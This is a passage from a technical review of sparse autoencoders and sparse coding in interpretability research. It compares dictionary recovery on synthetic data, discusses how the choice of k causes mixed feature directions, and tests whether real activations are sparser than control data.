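Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so when an SAE gives poor results on the network's activations, the cause could be the network, the dictionary or the encoder. Synthetic data remove this uncertainty because the researcher chooses the dictionary D, draws many codes z, and computes the activations x = Dz. A fitting method receives only the activations, and comparing its dictionary and codes with the originals shows how much it recovered. Because the data are generated from the sparse-coding model, these experiments can test ways of fitting the model but can't show that real activations fit it.

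Three papers compare SAEs with sparse coding on synthetic data. O'Neill and colleagues blame the encoder for SAEs' failures, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary. Measurements by Choi and colleagues largely explain this apparent disagreement.

### How to score recovery

A learned dictionary lists its atoms in an arbitrary order, so each learned atom must first be matched to a true one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For directions, the similarity is the cosine between the two atoms, and the score is the average over all pairs. A perfect dictionary scores 1, but random directions also score above 0 because the algorithm picks the best pairing. With 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, random directions would score about 0.14.

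The score for codes is the average correlation, over many inputs, between each learned feature's weight and its partner's true weight. Correlation ignores scale, so an encoder that returns 0.9 times every true weight still scores 1. The score falls when the encoder misses features, activates wrong ones or gets their relative strengths wrong. For a rare feature that is either present or absent, the correlation is roughly √(precision × recall). Precision is the share of the learned feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true feature's occurrences that it detects. A learned feature that detects every occurrence but is wrong half the time it activates scores about 0.71.

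Both scores are averages, so a score of 0.5 could mean that a method recovered half the features perfectly or all of them badly.

### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues' main experiments used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 features active in each activation. They ran three versions to separate computing codes from learning a dictionary.

In one version, they trained encoders directly on the true codes and compared the usual SAE encoder with a multilayer encoder, which has a hidden layer between the activation and the code. With 1,024 hidden units, the multilayer encoder's code correlation was about 0.1 higher. Wider multilayer encoders learned in fewer steps but needed more arithmetic per step, and encoders of every width overtook the SAE after about the same total computation. With 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the gap in correlation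 was slightly larger, and the multilayer encoders overtook the SAE after about 3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. They trained the encoders on the true codes in this larger experiment too, so it doesn't test dictionary learning.

In another version of the test, the methods used the true dictionary, with only the codes left to find. The multilayer encoder scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE, and solving for each code separately scored highest.

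In the remaining version, the methods had only 1,024 training activations. Sparse coding's codes scored more than 10 percent higher than those of any other method, with about as much computation as a multilayer encoder with 256 hidden units. Its atoms also scored about 10 percent higher than the SAE's. Solving for the codes again had given the best codes with the true dictionary, but when O'Neill and colleagues did this with the SAE's learned dictionary, the new codes were almost no better than those from the SAE's own encoder.

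The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because the true weights come from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative, and a ReLU can't return negative weights. Even if a ReLU encoder returned every positive weight exactly and set everything else to zero, its correlation with the true codes would be only 0.73. Scores were between 0.7 and 0.8 when neither the codes nor the dictionary was given, so the SAE may have been close to this limit. The paper's definition of sparse coding allows negative weights, which could explain much of its lead.

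These experiments also understate how well sparse coding can perform. O'Neill and colleagues used simple gradient descent, and a standard dictionary-learning program that solves the L1 problem with a different algorithm did much better on the same data. When they varied the numbers of features, dimensions and active features, sparse coding beat the SAE in nearly every setting, and its lead was larger where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. When some features were much more common than others, scores fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the tests where the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

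### Held-out combinations of features

All of these experiments drew training and test data from the same distribution. In March 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested combinations of features that never occur in training. When feature 1 is active in their training data, all other active features come from the first half of the list. The other features can occur in any combination when feature 1 is inactive. The test activations combine feature 1 with features from the second half, so each feature has appeared in training but the combination has not. Weights lie between 0 and 1, which removes the problem with negative weights.

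They also trained a simple classifier on codes of familiar combinations to decide whether the weight of feature 1 exceeds 0.5. The weight exceeds 0.5 in half of the held-out data, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

With the true dictionary, FISTA reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. Its code correlation was at least 0.95 at all sizes according to the paper's results section, but at least 0.83 according to the conclusion. In a separate test of different penalties, the correlation peaked at about 0.95 for λ between 0.1 and 0.5, so the higher figure may depend on a well-chosen penalty. The SAEs mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.5, far below either figure.

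The same experiments give an estimate of the constant in compressed sensing theory. With the true dictionary, recovery changed abruptly from poor to nearly perfect when d reached about 2k log(m/k), for m between 50 and 200 and k between 3 and 10. If the factor of 2 also held for a million features in 4,096 dimensions, a layer could support codes with k up to about 250, compared with 545 if the constant were one. The SAEs also improved with more dimensions, but scored only 0.2 to 0.5 even where the problem was easy for FISTA.

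Sparse coding with a learned dictionary did well only for small dictionaries. With up to 500 features, its accuracy on held-out combinations was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. At 10,000 features, its code correlation fell to about 0.3. The drop was similar on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that the cause was a wrong dictionary rather than difficulty with new combinations. At 5,000 features, the average cosine between learned and true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35 for both sparse coding and the SAEs.

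The SAEs, by contrast, did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and a stronger encoder did not fix this. In a small test with three features in a plane, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. Its codes for familiar combinations became almost perfect, but it coded every activation with the held-out combination as if the combination were a familiar one. The advantage that O'Neill and colleagues found for multilayer encoders may therefore not extend to combinations missing from the training data.

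### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

To find the source of the SAEs' errors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The code correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of from zero made no difference after 100 steps, as expected for a convex problem. They concluded that the dictionary, not the encoder, limited the SAEs' performance.

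The paper's results are more mixed than this conclusion implies. An appendix describes the re-solved codes as consistently better than the SAE's, especially on new combinations. With 5,000 features and a better choice of λ, re-solving raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, but this was still far below the result with the true dictionary.

The SAEs in this comparison were also weak. Their L1 penalty was so small that the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90 percent of all features in some tests. With so little sparsity, training does little to favor the true directions, since many other dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well.

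The exception was the TopK SAE with 100 features. Its dictionary directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, but only 49 percent of the features its encoder selected were correct. Codes that FISTA computed with the same dictionary had a correlation of about 0.87 on the held-out combinations. In the paper's experiment on training-set size, also with 100 features, the TopK encoder's codes reached 0.35 to 0.45. If the two experiments are comparable, replacing the encoder roughly doubled the correlation.

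In October 2026, Choi and colleagues repeated the replacement with dictionaries that varied widely in quality. Their activations have 768 dimensions, and the true dictionary has between 3,072 and 12,288 features, with 60 active on average. They trained each SAE on a million activations, then froze its dictionary and computed new codes with 50 steps of FISTA. The table shows the results when all features are equally common.

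| SAE | Number of features | Average cosine of directions | Code correlation with the encoder | Code correlation after re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
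| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

Re-solving the codes helps only when the dictionary is good. When its directions are nearly correct, most of the remaining error comes from the encoder, and FISTA removes most of that error. Even the best code describes the wrong features if the directions are wrong. This explains the results of both earlier papers, since O'Neill and colleagues saw the largest benefit when they supplied the true dictionary, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues mostly re-solved codes for poor dictionaries.

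The last row also shows that reconstruction is a poor measure of recovery. The TopK SAE with 12,288 features explained 40 percent of the variance of the activations, although its directions were barely better than random ones and its codes were almost unrelated to the true codes.

Re-solving for the codes after training can't show whether the encoder caused the bad dictionary. An SAE learns its dictionary from its encoder's codes, so errors in those codes may already have damaged the dictionary by the time the encoder is replaced. Testing this requires computing better codes throughout training.

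### Sparse coding throughout training

Choi and colleagues do this with their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL). For each batch of activations, it computes codes with FISTA, refits their weights, and updates the dictionary with a gradient step. Two additions distinguish it from ordinary sparse coding.

Refitting the selected features' weights without the L1 penalty undoes the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Shrinkage matters more during training than afterwards, because it can spoil a correct dictionary. Suppose atoms D₁ and D₂ are orthogonal, x = D₁ + D₂ and λ = 0.1. The L1 solution is (0.9, 0.9), which leaves a residual of 0.1D₁ + 0.1D₂. The next dictionary update moves both atoms towards this residual, so they tilt towards each other even though both were already correct. Since weights are never negative, these tilts don't cancel out over many inputs. After refitting,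 the code is (1, 1) and the residual is zero, so the update leaves the atoms unchanged.

The other addition is a penalty on similar atoms that are active together. For each active atom, the method finds the most similar other atom active on the same input. If their cosine similarity exceeds a chosen margin, the loss increases with the excess. The penalty doesn't apply to atoms that are never active together, so they can be as similar as needed to fit the data. It is meant to stop several atoms from converging on the same direction and sharing its weight.

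Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL in 16 synthetic settings, combining four dictionary sizes with four degrees of imbalance between common and rare features. They report nearly perfect recovery in all of them. With 6,144 features and frequencies inversely proportional to rank, ConSDL scored 0.95 for both directions and codes. The TopK SAE scored 0.55 for directions and 0.33 for codes, and the ReLU SAE scored 0.16 and 0.02. However, ConSDL activated about 106 features per input in this setting, well above the true average of at most 60.

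These results show that the activations contained enough information to recover the dictionary in settings where the SAEs failed. ConSDL also adds refitting and a new penalty, so the comparison can't establish that the SAEs' one-pass encoder alone caused the failure. Every method received five passes over the data, and the SAEs might have improved with more.

Results from an SAE that computes codes in several steps, by matching pursuit, are further evidence that a better encoding procedure is not always enough to learn an accurate dictionary. When all 6,144 features were equally common, its directions scored 0.99 and its codes 0.98, about the same as ConSDL. When feature frequencies fell with the 0.7th power of rank, its scores dropped to 0.25 and 0.11, while ConSDL's stayed at 0.99 or above. A ReLU SAE scored higher than the matching-pursuit SAE on these unequal frequencies, at 0.37 and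 0.20.

Training ConSDL took about 10 times as long per token as training a TopK SAE, and computing codes afterwards took about 22 times as long, for a dictionary of 12,288 atoms on a language model with 768-dimensional activations. FISTA takes up most of the training time, and refitting takes about a sixth.

### Why plain sparse coding failed at larger sizes

ConSDL succeeded with 12,288 features, which seems to contradict the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, where sparse coding failed with 10,000. Choi and colleagues tried to include that earlier method in their comparison but could not get stable results. They then removed refitting and the similarity penalty from their own method to see what each contributes.

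This ablation used real activations, not synthetic ones. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M, a small language model from EleutherAI. The runs used 12,288 atoms and had between 108 and 133 active features per token. Near-duplicates are atoms that point in almost the same direction as another atom, and the table's figure for them is an average over several similarity cutoffs.

| Method | λ | Atoms never used | Near-duplicate atoms | Variance explained |
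|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 3.0 | 9,767 | 2,144 | 0.69 |
| With refitting | 1.5 | 0 | 3,191 | 0.92 |
| With similarity penalty | 2.9 | 8,652 | 239 | 0.72 |
| With both | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |

Without refitting, sparse coding needed a sparsity penalty twice as large to reach a similar number of active features. A larger penalty shrinks the weights more and keeps more atoms out of the codes. Those atoms receive no updates, so they remain unused. Refitting fixed this problem but left thousands of duplicate atoms, which the similarity penalty removed. Without refitting, the similarity penalty reduced duplication but left most of the dictionary unused.

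On CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, plain sparse coding left no atoms unused but produced 9,270 near-duplicates. Refitting reduced these to 5,564, and both additions together reduced them to 1. Plain sparse coding therefore fails in different ways and to different degrees depending on the activations.

The ablation shows that shrinkage and duplication can ruin a large dictionary even with plenty of data (the Pythia runs used 500 million tokens). It doesn't establish that they caused the earlier synthetic failure, because a shortage of data is an equally plausible cause. In the experiment with 10,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 5,000 training activations with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared about five times on average. In the largest synthetic test by Choi and colleagues, each feature appeared nearly 5,000 times.

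A smaller experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggests how much the number of training activations matters. With 100 features and 100 activations, each feature appeared about 10 times, and sparse coding reached a code correlation of about 0.5. With 1,000 activations, each feature appeared about 100 times, and the correlation rose to 0.98. Matching that with 10,000 features would take 100,000 activations, 20 times as many as they used in their larger experiment. Running plain sparse coding and ConSDL on the same large synthetic dataset would separate the two explanations, but none of the three papers reports this test.

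SAEs did not benefit from more data in the same way. As the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 activations, the code correlations of the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE's fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. SAE dictionaries could still be a useful starting point for sparse coding. With 100 features, sparse coding starting from the TopK SAE's dictionary reached a correlation of 0.94 within 5 rounds of dictionary updates, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. With 5,000 or more features, neither start led to a good dictionary.

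### What independent features and random directions leave out

Choi and colleagues draw their feature directions at random, which makes them nearly orthogonal. Among 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, two typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, and the largest of the 75 million cosines is only about 0.2. The data therefore contain no pairs of features like "Christmas" and "December", whose directions might overlap strongly. One-pass encoders have the most trouble with such pairs, so these tests may overstate how well SAEs would do on a dictionary that contains similar features.

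These data also favor ConSDL's similarity penalty because no true directions are similar. Two similar atoms that are active together must therefore be a mistake, and pushing them apart helps. If true features that occur together had similar directions, the penalty could push correct atoms away from those directions.

The features are also active independently of one another. With 3,072 equally common features, each is active on about 2 percent of inputs, and any given pair occurs together about 380 times in a million activations. No feature is a special case of another, as "labrador" is of "dog", and no two features always occur together, so feature absorption, which both Dorrell and Peng and colleagues analysed, can't arise. Making some features rarer keeps them independent. The held-out combinations introduce a dependence only between feature 1 and the rest.

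The weights in the data of Choi and colleagues also make features easier to recover. About 95 percent of the nonzero weights lie between 0.6 and 1.6, so strong features seldom obscure weak ones. In the data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they vary more.

Both papers also fit dictionaries with the true number of atoms, and Choi and colleagues chose their sparsity settings knowing that the true average was 60. Neither number is known for a real network.

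## What happens when k is set too low or too high

Fitting a dictionary to a real network requires choosing how many features a code may use, either by setting k directly or by choosing a sparsity penalty. The more common view treats this choice as a trade-off, in which a higher k reconstructs activations more accurately, a lower k gives shorter codes, and no reasonably low k is wrong. Papers that take this view plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower error at each L0. The other view is that the network uses a certain number of features per input, so k has a right value, and any other value leads to wrong feature directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared the two views on synthetic data, and its results favour the second.

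### Mixed directions

The smallest experiment has five features with orthogonal directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40 percent of inputs, so an input has two active features on average. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are unrelated to one another. A BatchTopK SAE that used an average of two features per input learned all five directions correctly.

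Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then allowed an SAE an average of only 1.8 features and started training from the correct dictionary, so any errors at the end would mean that training had moved away from that dictionary rather than failed to find it. The atoms for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature's direction, but no components of one another.

When the correlation was negative, the four atoms gained a negative component of the first direction. Negative correlations are common in language. The paper's example is an atom for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component only because the two topics rarely occur together. The mixing grew as the allowed average fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the atoms hardly resembled the true directions.

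A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true average of 11 active features. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every atom was a mixture, and the atoms for common features were especially bad. With an L0 of 18, the SAE learned some mixtures, but many of its atoms were correct.

### Why the wrong dictionary reconstructs better

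A calculation with two features shows why training moves away from the correct dictionary. Let D₁ and D₂ be orthogonal, and let each feature be present independently in half of the inputs, with weight 1. The SAE can use only one feature per input. It picks the atom with the larger dot product with x and uses that dot product as the weight.

With the correct dictionary, the SAE perfectly reconstructs any input that has one feature or none. A quarter of the inputs have both features, and on these the SAE has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.25.

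Now tilt the first atom by an angle θ towards D₂ and leave the second atom where it is. When only feature 1 is present, the tilted atom no longer points exactly along x, and the squared error is sin²θ. When both features are present, the tilted atom captures part of each, and the error falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. The average error is now

¼ sin²θ + ¼(1 − sin 2θ).

For small angles, the first term grows like θ² while the second falls linearly with θ, so a slight tilt always reduces the error. The best angle is about 32 degrees, where the average error is 0.095, less than half that of the correct dictionary. At that angle, the first atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.85 with its own feature. If the SAE could use two features per input, the correct dictionary would have no error and tilting would not help.

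Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version of this result for any number of orthogonal features, assuming a TopK SAE with tied weights and no biases. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the average error, so gradient descent moves away from it. The 50-feature experiment has the same problem. At an L0 of 5, the SAE with the true directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed directions.

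The theorem does not fully explain the five-feature experiment. It requires only that features sometimes occur together, and it always predicts a tilt towards the omitted feature. In the experiment, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. A likely reason is the constant vector b, which the SAEs have and the theorem leaves out. This vector can supply the average contribution of a feature that the code omits. Another atom then only corrects for how much more or less common the omitted feature is when that atom is active. This correction is positive, zero or negative, depending on the correlation. Few pairs of real features are likely to be exactly uncorrelated, so the constant vector would rarely prevent mixing in practice.

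### The flaw in plots of error against L0

These results undermine the usual way of comparing methods. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted error against L0 on the 50-feature data for trained SAEs and for an SAE with the true directions. Below an L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower error, even those whose atoms barely resembled any true feature. A method that always found the true dictionary would lose this comparison, and its inventor might abandon it.

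The plot is misleading in this way only when L0 is below the true value, because with enough features per input the true dictionary reconstructs the data almost perfectly. But for a real network, nobody knows the true value. Treating k as a dial is still reasonable for someone who only wants a compact description of the activations, since at a low k the mixed dictionary describes them more accurately than the true one. It doesn't work for finding the features the network uses.

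Even when L0 is suitable, reconstruction can be a poor guide to whether an SAE has learned the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic synthetic dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are correlated, form hierarchies of parents and children, and differ widely in frequency. An average of 34 are active per input. The SAEs had only 4,096 atoms, since SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer atoms than there are features. SAEs that compute their codes by matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlapped more, and these SAEs explained even more of the variance but recovered the features less well. Their more flexible encoding let them fit the overlaps between features without learning the features themselves.

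### Why it is safer to start too high

Setting k too low early in training can cause errors that remain after k is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature data, for which the correct L0 is 11. One started at an L0 of 20 and the other at 2. Both moved gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong atoms at the end.

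Their explanation is that a low k makes mixed atoms a better solution than correct ones, so training settles firmly on them, and they remain a local minimum after k rises. With a high k, mixed atoms have no such advantage, so training can move away from them more easily. Makhzani and Frey had also started with a high k and lowered it, but they did so to prevent unused features.

It is less clear how large an error in k is tolerable. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues assumes that k equals the true number of active features, K, so they used simulations to test other values. Each simulated activation had 512 dimensions and exactly 8 active features. One dataset had 4,096 unrelated features, and another had 1,024 families, each with one parent feature and two child features. They trained TopK SAEs of several sizes on about a billion activations each, with nine values of k from 1 to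 32. They ranked the true features by frequency and measured how far down the ranking an SAE recovered at least 90 percent of them.

Peng and colleagues conclude that a suitable k is important but that there is some flexibility, though they don't say how much. Values far below 8 especially harmed the consistency of the codes. SAEs of different sizes could agree on a feature's direction and still disagree about which inputs activate it. In their SAEs for real embedding models, one broad feature disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes but remained when they raised k, which suggests that a low k was at least partly responsible.

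### Estimating k from the similarity of atoms

If a wrong k mixes the same features into many atoms, those atoms should become more similar to one another. Suppose the true directions are orthogonal, and two learned atoms that should represent different features each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same third feature. The two atoms then have a cosine of 0.09 with each other instead of 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose estimating k from the average of |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)| over all pairs of learned atoms, which they call decoder pairwise cosine similarity. Their method is to train SAEs at many values of L0 and look for the value with the lowest average.

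For the 50-feature data, the minimum was at the true value of 11. It stayed close to 11 when the researchers compressed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced the true directions to overlap slightly. When they gave the SAE only 25 atoms, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common ones. The right k therefore depends on the size of the fitted dictionary. An SAE too small to represent every feature should use fewer features per input than the network does. Even at 7.6, the narrow SAE's atoms contained some of the features that had no atom of their own.

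A dictionary can have a low average similarity and still be incorrect. For example, the orthogonal atoms D₁ to D₄ and their orthogonal replacements B₁ to B₄, from the discussion of when activations determine the dictionary, both have an average of zero. The measure also relies on the true directions having little systematic overlap. If related features such as "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, the correct dictionary would have a higher average, and the minimum might be at the wrong k.

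### What the estimates suggest for Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the measure to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using SAEs with 32,768 atoms. At layer 5, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Above 200, the curve was shallow over a wide range, so it shows a lower limit for k more clearly than a best value. At layer 12, the average similarity was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for this layer is about 200 to 250. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the minimum was clearer, and the sharp rise again began near 200.

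They compared these estimates with sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can recognise a labelled property of a text from only a few SAE features. Across more than 100 such tasks, the classifiers performed best at about the same L0, near 200. The differences were modest, with average F1 scores at layer 12 ranging from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 when each classifier used 16 features.

Because sparse probing uses human labels and doesn't depend on similarity between atoms, this agreement is good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for these models, but weaker evidence that the right value is exactly 200. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested sparse probing on the SynthSAEBench data by comparing the probing scores of 35 SAEs with how well each SAE had recovered the known features. On tasks involving features that an SAE of this size could be expected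 to learn, probing scores had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the accuracy of the learned directions, but only −0.22 to 0.52 with how accurately the features activated.

One reason for the difference is that the classifier can set its own threshold for each feature, so it doesn't penalise a feature that is also weakly active on many irrelevant inputs. The feature directions stayed accurate at large L0, but for most types of SAE the activations became less accurate once L0 passed an optimum. The best L0 for probing may therefore be higher than the L0 at which features activate most accurately.

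The SynthSAEBench experiments show what causes this fall. Raising L0 made learned features detect more of the true occurrences but also activate more often when the true feature was absent. An L0 of 25 suited most types of SAE, below the true average of 34, as expected for a dictionary with a quarter of the true number of features. The best SAEs at any L0 reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the activations with the true labels averaged 0.97.

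An L0 of 200 also fits poorly with the idea that a model as small as Gemma-2-2B stores a million features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimated from synthetic experiments that recovering k active features out of m takes about 2k log(m/k) dimensions. Recovering 200 out of a million would therefore take about 3,400 dimensions, but Gemma-2-2B's layers have 2,304.

### Other ways to choose k

JumpReLU SAEs may offer a simpler clue to the right k. On the 50-feature toy data, a wide range of sparsity penalties produced an L0 close to the true value of 11. If L0 also hardly changes with the penalty on real activations, the value it stays near would be a natural candidate for k. However, this behaviour depends on the training method, and the toy data have well-separated features.

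Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to adjust k automatically during training. Their procedure starts with a high L0, changes it every 100 steps, estimates whether the average similarity between atoms is rising or falling, and moves L0 towards the value that minimizes this similarity. It worked very well on the toy data but needed a lot of tuning for language models, because the similarity changes little near its minimum and the atoms take many steps to respond to a change in L0.

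Two earlier methods avoid the similarity measure. One, based on minimum description length, selects the SAE that allows the most compact encoding of the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, which rules out comparing different values of L0 for a fixed dictionary size. The other, approximate feature activation, adds features to each input's code until the code's Euclidean norm is close to the activation's. The two norms would be equal if the atoms were orthogonal and the code were exact. This method appears to select far more features than most researchers consider usable.

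### Whether one k can suit every input

A TopK SAE uses the same number of features on every input, so k can be wrong for many inputs even when it equals the average number of active features. With 10,000 independent, equally common features and an average of 20 active, about 44 percent of inputs have more than 20. A TopK SAE with k = 20 has to leave out features on these inputs, and by the theorem on mixing, the correct dictionary is then not a local minimum if the SAE is tied and has no biases. With k = 30, only about 1 percent of inputs exceed the limit, but a typical input has only about 20 active features, so the SAE can also use about ten that are absent. A single k is right for every input only if all inputs have the same number of active features, as they do in the simulations of Peng and colleagues.

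BatchTopK lets the number of active features vary between inputs, but it applies the same threshold to every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that a single threshold is too rigid when they computed the dot products between atoms and activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If atoms are not mixtures, most of these dot products should be close to zero. They were widely spread at an L0 of 10 or 2,000 and much more concentrated at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero, but a separate group was large. The researchers suspect that 750 is too high for some features and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, which may explain why they did better than BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing at high L0.

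Other methods choose k separately for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity from its activation, then converts the estimate into a value of k between a fixed minimum and maximum. More complex texts receive more features because the method is designed to increase k with estimated complexity, so this is not evidence that the network itself uses more features for these texts.

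*SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns the number of features for each input together with the rest of the SAE. The learned number correlates closely with the complexity of both images and texts, which is better evidence that one k does not suit all inputs. The method needs more computation, and training must move carefully from a soft selection of features to a strict one. Its trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is competitive, but this doesn't show that the number chosen for an input is the number of features the network used. A complex input could be harder to reconstruct with the atoms the SAE has learned.

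### The values used in released SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed openly available SAEs with a listed L0 and found that most had an L0 below 100. More recent releases are still mostly below their estimate for Gemma-2-2B. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. The collection labels SAEs by L0 instead of recommending a single value. For the highest category, the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* gives a range of 60 to 150, while *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives 90 to 150.

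Qwen-Scope is a similar collection for the Qwen language models. According to Alibaba Cloud, it has 14 sets of SAEs for seven models. The Qwen team set k to 50 for one of the smaller models. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the team set k to 100 and used four times as many atoms, although the activations of both models have 2,048 dimensions.

| SAEs | Model | Number of atoms | k or target L0 |
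|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | about 16,000 to 1 million | 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-2B | 32,768 | 50 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131,072 | 100 |
| Peng and colleagues | two text-embedding models | 512 to 131,072 | 32 to 128, mostly rising with size |

If the estimate of 200 to 250 also held for these models, every value in the table would be too low, and the SAEs would contain many mixed directions. But the estimate comes from one layer of an older model and a dictionary of 32,768 atoms, and the right k could differ between models, layers and dictionary sizes. The experiment with 25 atoms suggests that larger dictionaries need a higher k. Qwen and Peng et al. both raised k for their larger dictionaries, whereas the Gemma Scope 2 model card lists the same three ranges for dictionaries that differ in size by a factor of about 60.

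## Whether real activations are sparser than control data

Researchers often cite low reconstruction error as evidence that the sparse-coding model fits a real network. For example, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) justifies its sparsity assumption by citing the small errors of SAEs with 8,192 atoms. For the text model BGE-base, the error was 0.19 at k = 32 and 0.13 at k = 128.

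Such figures mean little without knowing how well the same number of atoms would fit data that have no sparse structure. The simplest control is noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, and no dictionary can fit it beyond a certain limit. Any k atoms span a subspace of at most k dimensions, which captures on average at most a share p = k/d of a random vector's squared length. For a k-dimensional subspace, the probability of capturing a larger share q or more is at most

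exp(−(d/2)[p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]).

Multiplying this probability by the number of possible supports gives an upper bound on the probability that any of them captures that much. The limit is roughly the value of q at which the product equals 1.

| d | m | k | Most of the noise that any dictionary can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 8,192 | 32 | 51% |
| 768 | 8,192 | 128 | 92% |
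| 4,096 | 16,384 | 64 | 23% |
| 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 97% |

BGE-base has 768 dimensions, so its fit at k = 32 is much better than a fit to noise could be. A good fit at k = 128 is much weaker evidence of sparsity.

Beating this kind of noise is still an easy test, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction carries 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. This direction comes from massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. An SAE that reproduces it scores well whatever else it misses. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside that direction.

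Data can also look sparse because they occupy few dimensions. If all activations lay in a 20-dimensional subspace, a dictionary of 21 atoms could reproduce each activation exactly using at most 20 atoms, even if the activations were pure noise within the subspace. A convincing control should therefore resemble the activations in every way except sparse structure.

### The first direct test

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested sparsity directly by applying the same sparse-coding method to activations and to control data. They minimised the nonnegative L1 objective by alternating between gradient steps on the dictionary and a greedy search for the codes. The search resembles matching pursuit, but it subtracts λ/2 from each weight and stops when the next weight would be zero or negative. They found λ worked best at about a tenth of the largest weight.

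They considered four measures of the resulting codes:

- the number of nonzero weights
- the final value of the objective
- the average coefficient norm, which is the sum of the weights divided by the largest weight
- the normalised loss, which is the objective divided by λ times the largest weight

The final value of the objective changes when all activations are multiplied by a constant, so it can't be compared between layers or models. The normalised loss removes this dependence. In the report's symbols it is

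(‖x − Dz‖²/λ + z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) / (largest weight),

with the numerator and the denominator each averaged over the data. For a perfect reconstruction it equals the average coefficient norm, and if k weights are equal and all others are zero, both measures equal k. Any unexplained part of x increases the normalised loss, so leaving out features doesn't automatically lower it.

Counting nonzero weights overestimated the number of features, probably because a method that fits noisy activations adds many tiny weights. For example, the code (1, 0.9, 0.02, 0.01) has four nonzero weights but an average coefficient norm of 1.93.

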